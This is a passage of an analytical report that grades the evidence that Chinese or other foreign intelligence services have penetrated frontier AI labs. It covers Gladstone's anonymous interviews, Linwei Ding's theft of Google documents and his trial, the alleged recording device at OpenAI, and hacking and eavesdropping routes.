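The most serious statement in the testimony is that nation-state actors were regularly stealing model weights. Repeated thefts would establish claim 3, that labs have suffered breaches, and would probably mean that somebody had continuing access. But the brothers attribute the statement only to "lab insiders". They name no lab, model, date or country, and they don't say whether these people had investigated a theft or only heard about one. A member of the security team who had handled such a case would be a far better witness than a researcher repeating a rumour, so we can't grade the statement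 without knowing which they were.

A researcher told the brothers that people at his lab had a running joke that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably watching everything it did. He knew of the joke first-hand, but the word "probably" indicates that the spying was a guess. The joke does show that employees found the idea believable enough to laugh about. In a footnote, the brothers cite public incidents, including phishing emails to OpenAI staff and a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, as proof that the concerns were justified.

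A former OpenAI researcher objected to the brothers' view that lab executives underestimate foreign spies. He thought that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and didn't care, because falling behind in the race would hurt them more than bad security would. He stressed that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. He then said they knew that China "has probably penetrated them". This was a guess about what other people believed, and he qualified the belief itself with "probably".

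The most detailed account, of two security flaws at OpenAI, also comes from a former researcher there (the brothers don't say whether it was the same one). The first flaw, which the report partly redacts, could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. The second, found by people OpenAI had hired or employed to attack its systems, would in his judgment have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers without anyone noticing. Together, the flaws would have let someone reach the weights and copy them off the servers. He said that the security team and management knew about both flaws but left them open for months, and that he didn't know whether anyone had since fixed them.

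His knowledge of the flaws seems to have been largely first-hand, and he said OpenAI had recorded the second one in internal documents and on Slack. If he was right, OpenAI was vulnerable to theft for a while, but he did not say that anyone had stolen from it. The brothers suggest in a footnote that China probably knew about the flaws, because the news had reached even them. But they heard it from a former employee who agreed to an interview. China would have needed an employee willing to talk to it, or some other way in, and it remains an open question whether it had either.

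**Google's research.** A former senior intelligence official told the brothers about non-public cases in which "the Chinese" acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students in China. The official may have learned this from an investigation, in which case it would be some of the best evidence of an actual loss. The brothers don't say how the research got out. A spy or hacker could have taken it, or someone at Google could have shown a draft to a colleague at a Chinese university. They also don't say that it was AI research, though they offer it as an example of how Chinese espionage affects AI. The story should be easier to check than most, because many students would have seen the material, but the brothers give no title, date or university to start from.

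The brothers told Perrigo about two attacks on AI data centres that do not appear in the public text of their report, although the redactions may cover them. In one, somebody attacked a leading American technology company's data centre and stole intellectual property. The other targeted a particular component at a similar site and would have shut the site down for months if it had worked. The brothers learned of both attacks while talking to national security officials and data centre operators, so their account is second-hand. As Perrigo reports it, they did not say who was behind either attack or what intellectual property was stolen, so it may not have included model weights.

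**Check-ins at Berkeley.** A former senior national security executive said that Chinese students in one dormitory at the University of California, Berkeley, panicked when a power cut took down the internet. They had to check in at set times, he said, and feared that their families in China would suffer if they missed a check-in. A mother might not get her medicine, for example. The student in charge of the dormitory told American counterintelligence staff, and the executive told the brothers, so the story had passed through several people before it reached print. It is about pressure on students and is not direct evidence about anyone at a lab.

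The brothers write that in 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official role, people were already giving them updates on labs' unpublished training runs. Like the party gossip that Aschenbrenner described, this is good evidence that people talked loosely about the labs' work, but weak evidence that Chinese intelligence has penetrated them.

| Testimony | Source | Grade | Is China named? | Claim it bears on |
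|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab "almost certainly severely penetrated" | Former defence official | Assessment; basis unknown | Yes | 4 |
| States regularly stole weights | Lab insiders | Unknown | No | 3 |
| "The leading Chinese AI lab" | Lab researcher | Guess | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI's leaders know China has "probably" got in | Former OpenAI researcher | Guess | Yes | 4 |
| Two open flaws exposed weights | Former OpenAI researcher | Largely first-hand | No | 2 |
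| Unpublished Google research reached Chinese students | Former senior intelligence official | Possibly first-hand; no details | Yes | 3 |
| Theft from an AI data centre | Officials or operators, through the brothers | Second-hand | No | 3 |
| Students' compulsory check-ins | Former senior national security executive | Second-hand | Yes | None directly |
| News of training runs reached outsiders | The brothers | First-hand | No | 2 |

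The clearly first-hand testimony is about weak security. Witnesses who say that China has penetrated a lab are guessing or have not explained how they know.

Edouard Harris told The Washington Times in 2024 about a security official at an unnamed lab who had reportedly told an employee not to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. An insider had relayed the conversation to Harris and his brother. They were right to find the official's reasoning odd, because a thief has good reason to hide what he stole. But if thieves do hide what they steal, the absence of a similar Chinese model is weak evidence either way about whether a theft occurred.

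### OpenAI's reply and a partial endorsement

In a statement to Perrigo about the two alleged flaws, an OpenAI spokesperson said it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect the company's current security practices. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had a rigorous security programme and that a board committee oversaw it.

OpenAI did not deny in this reply that the flaws existed. "Outdated" would naturally describe flaws that the company had since fixed, and the former researcher didn't know whether it had. OpenAI also had a fair complaint, because the version of the report that Perrigo saw left out the technical details needed to rebut the claims. But the reply doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether anyone had used the second flaw. If that flaw really did let employees copy weights without detection, OpenAI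 could not find out by fixing it later. The statement as Perrigo quotes it also doesn't address whether China has a source at the company.

The brothers acknowledge that several researchers told them lab security had improved somewhat over the previous year, though not nearly enough to keep out a state.

Greg Allen, who directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supported part of their argument. He told Perrigo that criminal gangs had gained access to the chip designer Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. He saw "a bad offense / defense mismatch" between Chinese attackers and American AI firms. Allen is an independent expert and he endorsed claim 2, but he based his view on a comparison with a chip designer, not on evidence from an AI lab. In the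 remarks Perrigo quotes, he did not say that China had penetrated the labs.

Allen did not automatically side with Gladstone. A year earlier, he had told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the first report's proposal to outlaw training runs above a certain size.

### Criticism of the firm and its method

Most published criticism is of the 2024 report, and little of it is about espionage. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the data scientist David Bader said the report contained "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". According to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had been interested in the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal destroys humanity. That interest might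 explain why he takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, but it has little bearing on whether a former defence official told him about Chinese spies.

Financial and political interests are a more serious concern. Gladstone earns its money by briefing officials about AI, and TIME noted that the 2024 report recommended heavy government spending on educating officials about AI. Beall had by then left the firm to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise unlimited donations) that launched the day the report came out. It planned to raise millions of dollars and wanted Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of the year.

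Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had asked Gladstone for neutral technical analysis, and that the firm had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the outcome. He said that Beall ran the super PAC independently and that Gladstone had no part in choosing its launch date. His answer addresses the suspicion that someone else paid for the conclusions, but the firm still has an interest in officials being worried enough to want more briefings, which its 2025 report repeatedly offers to give in person.

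The firm's interests matter more here than they would in a study with public data, because readers can't question the anonymous witnesses and depend on the brothers' judgment about whom to believe and which remarks to print. Those interests don't make the brothers wrong, and almost every expert on a danger benefits when people take it seriously. The 2025 report also doesn't read like an advertisement for a single policy. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, took their list of vulnerabilities as a reason not to start a national superintelligence project.

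The other complaint was that the interviews were unscientific. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the 2024 report but pointed VentureBeat to a social media post that he said summed up his view. A commenter under the post joked that a Twitter poll would produce more representative data.

The interviewees were not a random sample. Jeremie Harris told TIME that Gladstone had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs were on a safe path, so the firm probably heard from a disproportionate number of worried people. This would be a serious problem for estimating how many lab employees think their security is bad. It matters much less for finding spies, because most employees have no idea whether their lab has one. An investigator who had worked on a real case would be a better source than a representative poll of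 employees, who would mostly be guessing.

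## Access through employees: how it works and the known cases

Court cases are more reliable than Gladstone's anonymous interviews as evidence of how employees come to pass secrets to a foreign state, because prosecutors have to produce logs, messages and payment records that the defence can challenge. But the cases are a skewed sample, because the most careful spies are the least likely to be prosecuted.

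### How a service gets a person inside

The most direct method is to recruit someone who already works at the company. The best-documented Chinese example comes from the aircraft industry. In 2017 Yanjun Xu, an officer in the MSS's Jiangsu branch using a false name, helped arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The hosts paid the engineer's expenses and a fee. Xu later asked him for technical information, and then for a list of the files on his work laptop. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer. An American jury convicted Xu of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

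A paid talk is a sensible way to begin recruiting an engineer. Someone who has accepted a fee and said slightly too much may find it awkward to refuse the next request or to report the first. The invitation would also look normal in AI, where researchers often give talks.

A recruited employee is probably the most useful source an intelligence service can have. They already have access, their behaviour at work barely changes, and the service can ask them for the specific material it lacks. But they can supply only what they can access through their job.

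An intelligence service can also threaten people. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men for their part in a Chinese campaign to make a former official living in New Jersey return to China. The organizers had flown his elderly father over from China to deliver the message. Chinese officials therefore do use relatives to put pressure on people in the United States, as some of Gladstone's interviewees said, but in this case they wanted the man to return and were not after a company's files. No public case shows them doing this to an employee of a frontier lab.

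We can't infer much from that absence, because a coerced employee may receive no money for investigators to trace, and someone who fears for their parents has a strong reason to keep quiet. Coercion also has drawbacks for the intelligence service, since a frightened source may hand over as little as possible or go to the FBI.

Planting an applicant takes longer than recruiting an existing employee. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He got neither job, and pleaded guilty in 2010. To plant a researcher at a frontier lab, an intelligence service would need someone good enough at AI for the lab to hire, and such a person can earn a lot without spying. Office staff and contractors would be easier to place, but most of them would see less of the research.

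Finally, a state can use incentives such as talent programmes and start-up grants to reward people who leave their employer with files, even if it did not pick them out beforehand. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. The trade secrets he took concerned technology for detecting missile launches. Prosecutors said he had applied to Chinese talent programmes.

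An employee who leaves this way takes one copy of the files and whatever they remember, and both go out of date. This isn't penetration, because no intelligence service has continuing access to the company. The best-documented theft from a frontier lab was of this kind.

### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, which gave him access to confidential documents about the chips and machines inside them. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

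The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes him copying material from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading them.

Prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets and sorted them into seven categories. These covered the design of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs, and of its machines for running chips bought from another company, as well as a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. No category covered model weights. The files would mainly have helped someone building a large AI data centre who already had the chips.

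It isn't clear how much the documents would have helped. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, testified that it was "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. According to the news site The Wire China, a Chinese recruiter told Ding that one prospective employer worried Google's infrastructure was so custom-built that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. But a company could learn from Google's design choices without rebuilding its system.

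### The Chinese companies and the talent programme

Ding had been looking for a job in China since August 2020, when he began messaging the recruiter, Julian Li, on WeChat. Li put him in touch with six companies, with little success. In April 2022 Li introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. They spoke in May, the month of Ding's first uploads, and in June Yuan offered him the job at about $14,800 a month.

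That August, Yuan sent Ding a screenshot mentioning Google's internal website and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that Google's documents were confidential, but that what someone knew was not confidential once they had left the job. He was partly right, because engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but American law can protect a trade secret even if someone has only memorized it.

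Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 without telling Google about Rongshu. He and Yuan planned to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They asked several large Chinese investors for money, and all declined. One, Sinovation Ventures, complained that the pitch left out many technical points. That is a little surprising if Ding was drawing freely on 14,000 pages of Google's documents.

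He left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan. He needed references to get into MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors said he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president he had never met, and downloaded a voice changer the day before MiraclePlus was due to telephone. They also said his product video showed Google's technology. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake. At its investor day in November 2023, he promised in his slides to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

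Most of his contacts with the Chinese state came that autumn. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). He met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with part of a university in Sichuan. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and an industry ministry think tank. In December he applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, saying he would help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

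These organisations are roughly the customers and backers that any Chinese start-up selling supercomputer software might look for, and none is an intelligence service. Ding also approached them openly. This is hard to reconcile with his being a secret agent. The state may still have obtained what he took, since any of these organisations could have asked him for it later.

### How the theft went unnoticed

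Google's defences were good on paper. According to the indictment, it logged file transfers and restricted the most sensitive documents to people who needed them. It also had an alert for "impossible" locations, meant to go off when an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another.

The monitoring software relied partly on labels such as a document's author and the internal folder it came from. A Google security engineer testified that copying the contents into Notes removed those labels. There was also too much activity to review. According to The Wire China, Google's systems recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, and around three trillion data points about employees' activity.

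Ding got around the location alert by lending his badge to his intern. She scanned it at the office on at least three days in December 2023 while he was in China. His laptop was connecting from a Chinese address, so the alert should still have worked, but nobody at Google noticed the mismatch. The intern testified that employees often scanned one another's badges after Google told them to return to the office.

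Google's security team did catch a smaller upload that month, of 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator called Ding on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted Google's confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Ding then downloaded the earlier files from the cloud to his own computer, booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned.

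Google found the main theft nineteen months after the first upload, and only after someone outside the company told it about Ding's presentation in Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google's logs seem to have been useful mainly once its investigators knew whom to look up. The FBI searched Ding's house on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

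Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the trial judge describing Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If Ding could still copy files for a year at one of the world's richest technology companies, a careful employee with professional help could probably have done better. This is strong evidence for claim 2, that the labs could not stop a determined state, at least given Google's security in 2023.

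### Theft, economic espionage and the judge's ruling

A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, offences that differ mainly in who the thief means to help. Each category of documents led to one count of each offence.

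| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, an organisation it controls, or its agent |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the theft will harm the owner | That the theft will benefit that foreign state or body |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

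Economic espionage therefore depends on what the thief knew or intended, not on who gave the orders. Someone who copies files to sell a product to a state-owned company can be guilty without ever having met a spy.

Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold DuPont's secrets to Chinese state-owned companies, was the first person convicted of economic espionage by a federal jury. He lost his appeal (Dechert, *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*, 2017). Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit (2024), upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric, for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Prosecutors said he meant to benefit Chinese companies and universities as well as the state. Neither conviction depended on evidence of a handler from the MSS.

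In 2025 Ding's judge, Vince Chhabria, let the espionage charges go to trial because of a memo about marketing Zhisuan's services to public universities and city governments. But he also wrote, in a ruling that PYMNTS quotes, that Ding's alleged intent to benefit China, "as opposed to benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing, seems dubious".

Ding had uploaded the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing after the verdict, Judge Chhabria told prosecutors that it was "very hard" for him to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. They replied that Ding could have had the plan from the beginning, and that his downloads in December were part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not argued at trial that the downloads were a theft.

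On August 20, 2026, the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the seven theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes a passage in which the judge wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

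In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a US Department of Justice press release from the day after the verdict, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". He called it the first conviction ever on AI-related economic espionage charges. The judge has since overturned that conviction, so it can no longer be cited as proof of Chinese state spying.

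Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

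In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment vehicles connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions applies to anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The department did not have to show that the Chinese government was involved, so the sanctions do not contradict the judge.

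Ding's case best supports the third of the five claims about China and the labs, that a lab has suffered a breach. He was an insider who took confidential AI documents out of Google while working for Chinese companies, but The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the documents to anyone. The case does not directly support the fourth claim, that a Chinese intelligence service has a source inside a lab.

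### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer arrested at OpenAI in October 2026, is accused of planting a secret recording device, which sounds much more like traditional spying. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2025 after five years at Meta and was an engineering lead working on OpenAI's platform for AI agents.

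On September 30, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder behind the television in a conference room where executives often discussed confidential research and plans. It was plugged into a USB port and hidden with a piece of toilet paper. OpenAI said the device was sophisticated, with strong encryption and a way of sending out data that was meant to avoid detection. The FBI alleges that Alfozan had used his wife's account in the preceding days to ask a chatbot about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders, and that he used a work tool to look up where executives met.

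On October 5, according to the FBI, a camera filmed him checking behind the television for the device, which was no longer there. At about the same time, he allegedly left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. Forlini treats his return to the first room as a further security failure, since OpenAI said it had restricted his access to parts of the office. It may have been, but OpenAI was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and footage of a suspect looking for a missing bug is useful evidence.

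OpenAI dismissed him on October 9, the day of his arrest. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone in that room would have recorded the executives' plans and the progress of their research, and OpenAI's protections for its weights would not have prevented that. Neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak by the time of the announcement.

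Prosecutors raised the Saudi connection when they argued that Alfozan would flee if released. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, lists their allegations. Alfozan had been in frequent contact on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 this person wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. After his arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to help fund his bail, and the Saudi government bought plane tickets for his wife and baby son.

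These contacts could be innocent. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI, so it would want to hire a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and consulates often help citizens in trouble with the law. But the contacts also fit a recruitment like the one Xu attempted, with a good job in place of a fee. The public allegations don't include any message in which a Saudi official asks the engineer for information or for a recording.

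Alfozan's lawyers disputed that he was likely to flee. A judge ordered him held anyway on October 19, calling the risk that he would not appear in court "significant" (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On November 24 he won release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying on OpenAI for the Saudi government. He must pay half of the bond himself, and three old friends are guaranteeing the rest (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). His lawyer told reporters that he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

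A bail decision does not determine guilt, and prosecutors may have more evidence than they have shown. An earlier case suggests what evidence would be convincing. Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000 from an adviser to the Saudi crown prince while looking up information about the kingdom's critics. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Like Ding, he asked the trial judge to overrule the jury. His judge refused, in a ruling included in the US Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2025).

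If the charge against Alfozan is true, one employee with a small device could get a microphone into a room where OpenAI's leaders discussed their secrets. A Chinese source could presumably have done the same. But the search found the device, apparently within days, which is some evidence that OpenAI was looking for spies and could catch one.

### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before moving to OpenAI. The lawsuit sometimes comes up in discussions of Chinese espionage, but xAI feared that OpenAI, an American competitor, would benefit. At most, the case supports the view that an engineer at a frontier lab can take valuable files. It also illustrates why a suspicious download is weak evidence of spying, since engineers change jobs often, rivals pay them well, and some will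 be tempted to take their work with them.

The Next Web mentions that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an employee of the chip designer Nvidia in a chip-smuggling investigation. Smuggled chips could matter a great deal to China, but smuggling them does not give anyone access to a lab's secrets, and Nvidia is a supplier to the frontier labs rather than one itself.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have been publicly charged in the United States with spying on a frontier lab for a Chinese intelligence service. I think this is only weak evidence against the claim that every lab has such a spy. Prosecutors can charge only people they have found, and the FBI may prefer to watch a known source, or feed them false information, rather than reveal the case in court. Ding's prosecution also shows how hard it is to prove a link to the Chinese state, even with the defendant's own messages and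 slides.

Holding the state itself responsible can be even harder. The Justice Department charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, with economic espionage over DuPont's trade secrets. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the department permanently dropped the case in July 2026, after about 15 years.

### The dispute over Chinese-born staff

People who want the labs to treat Chinese-born employees as a special risk usually argue that these employees could be coerced, not that they are disloyal. An engineer may have no wish to help the Chinese government, but if their parents live in Chengdu, officials there can visit them. The engineer may also own a flat in China or hope to move back. China's 2017 intelligence law also makes it legally risky to refuse to help. An American with no family in China is much harder to threaten in this way.

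This argument is serious and shouldn't be dismissed as prejudice, but it doesn't show that birthplace is a good way to find spies. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 employees, of whom 600 were born in China, and that three of those 600 are Chinese sources. The other 597, or 99.5%, are innocent. Suppose also that the lab has a check that catches every source but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag the three sources and about 30 innocent people if used on the 600, and about 150 innocent people if used on all 3,000 employees.

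Watching only Chinese-born staff would thus avoid four-fifths of the false alarms, which is why the idea appeals to some security officials. But in this invented example, every source was born in China. A service that knows a lab watches only those employees will look for someone else, as Chinese intelligence did when it paid Shriver. Alfozan would not have been watched either.

An earlier Justice Department effort of this kind, the China Initiative, began in 2018 under the first Trump administration. It was supposed to focus on economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. The Wire China describes the prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. MIT Technology Review compiled the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and that courts had so far convicted only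 about a quarter of them all. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, saying it would pursue Chinese espionage in other ways.

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, was the first academic tried under the initiative. According to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, the FBI admitted that it had kept him under surveillance for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. The case began as a search for a spy, but by the end it was a dispute over paperwork. The jury could not agree on any of the six charges, and the judge then acquitted Hu, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA, which was funding his research.

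Defenders of tough enforcement can fairly reply that weak cases against professors don't show that Chinese theft from companies is rare. Xu was an intelligence officer, and Ding took thousands of pages from Google. One of Ding's prosecutors told the jury that it was no crime to want to help China succeed, and that the crime was taking someone else's technology.

Even Ding's case has raised suspicions of profiling. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records Chhabria saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He did not think this made Ding innocent, and he later upheld the theft convictions. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Chhabria also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

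Suspicion can harm security as well as the people under it. A 2023 study by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found widespread fear that was leading many to consider leaving the country. The survey covered academics, not lab employees, and people who think about leaving often stay. But if a lab drives an innocent researcher back to China, that person takes everything they remember with them, without any espionage. Employees who feel under suspicion may also be slower to report threats against their families, and such reports are one of the few ways a lab could learn of coercion.

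A lab can reduce the danger by checking how employees behave, without asking where they were born. Ding held a second job, lent out his badge, connected from China without permission and moved files to a private account. Each of these would be worth investigating in any employee. Such checks would do less to stop someone who describes their work over the phone under pressure from Beijing, and the argument from coercion is strongest in that case. Birthplace would not identify that person either, although it might help a lab see which employees most need a safe way to ask for help.

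## Access from outside: hacking, eavesdropping and mass querying

An intelligence service with nobody on a lab's staff can still hack into the lab's computers, or those of a company the lab relies on, and eavesdrop on the lab's employees. Access to a computer system can last longer than a human source, who may change jobs. But hackers have to work out which files matter, which an employee would already know.

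### Ways in without an employee

Stealing a login is often the easiest way to start. Hackers may send an employee to a false login page, or try a few common passwords on many accounts until one works (password spraying). The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) attributes one such campaign, against more than 340 mostly American organisations, to a China-linked group it calls Murky Panda. An intruder who logs in with a real password looks like the employee, so the lab has to detect them by their unusual behaviour.

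A stolen login gives an intruder only the access its owner had. Someone who breaks into a recruiter's email account still has to reach the research servers, find the right files and move them out, and the lab has a chance to catch the intruder at each step.

Hackers can also exploit a flaw in the software itself. CrowdStrike reports that another China-linked group, Warp Panda, did this at technology organisations in North America and then kept its access. Keeping access would turn a breach into penetration, but CrowdStrike's summary doesn't name the organisations.

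A lab also has to trust its suppliers, because some of the companies that rent it servers or sell it software hold its data or can access its systems. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that someone had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics firm it used, and taken the names and email addresses of users of OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI said the intruder had not entered its own systems, and it did not blame a state.

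In 2023, a Chinese group's hack of Microsoft showed how much can depend on one supplier. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to create proof that someone had logged in. With the key, the hackers could forge that proof for other people without their passwords. The law firm Paul Hastings cites the incident as an example of Chinese hackers getting into senior officials' email. A US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, counted more than 500 victims, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. When the panel reported in April 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

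The State Department discovered that intrusion using detailed logs that it had paid extra for. A lab that keeps its email or research with a cloud company likewise depends on security that it can't fully inspect. But the known damage in 2023 was stolen email, and the best-known victims were officials. The incident makes it more plausible that China could get into a lab through its cloud provider, though it doesn't show that China has done so.

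The labs' programmers, like programmers everywhere, also use free software packages that outsiders maintain. According to CrowdStrike, North Korean hackers tampered with one of these packages, Axios (unrelated to the news site), which programmers download 100 million times a week. Such an attack reaches many companies at once, and the hackers can decide afterwards which to pursue.

**Hardware made in China.** Data centres contain a lot of equipment that Chinese factories make or assemble, such as power supplies and circuit boards. An intelligence service that tampered with a part before delivery would have a way in before anyone switched the machine on. In the most famous case of this kind, which remains unconfirmed, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server boards sold by the American firm Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost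 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it. Bloomberg stood by the story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

The risk also depends on which part someone has tampered with. An electrical transformer can't read files, though a state might use one to cut the power. A chip close to a server's processor could in principle reach the data, but it would still have to get the data past the lab's monitoring, and sending out a model's weights that way would take a long time.

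**Eavesdropping** suits stealing algorithmic secrets much better than stealing weights. An employee allegedly planted the recorder at OpenAI, but an outsider may be able to eavesdrop without an employee's help, since a hacked phone can record the meetings its owner attends. In November 2024 the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers working with China had broken into several American telephone companies and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people. Most of these people worked in government or politics, and the agencies did not mention AI researchers.

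Eavesdropping leaves little or nothing in a lab's server logs. But most office talk is useless to a foreign state, and someone who understands AI has to sort through it.

### The hacker in OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* reports that OpenAI said the hacker had not reached source code or customer data.

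Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Fortune (2024) reports that they also did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

"No known ties" is a limited finding. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or servers from other cases, but it had no chance to look at the time. A private individual can also sell what he has taken. Still, no public evidence contradicts OpenAI's conclusion, and the reports don't support citing this breach as an example of Chinese spying.

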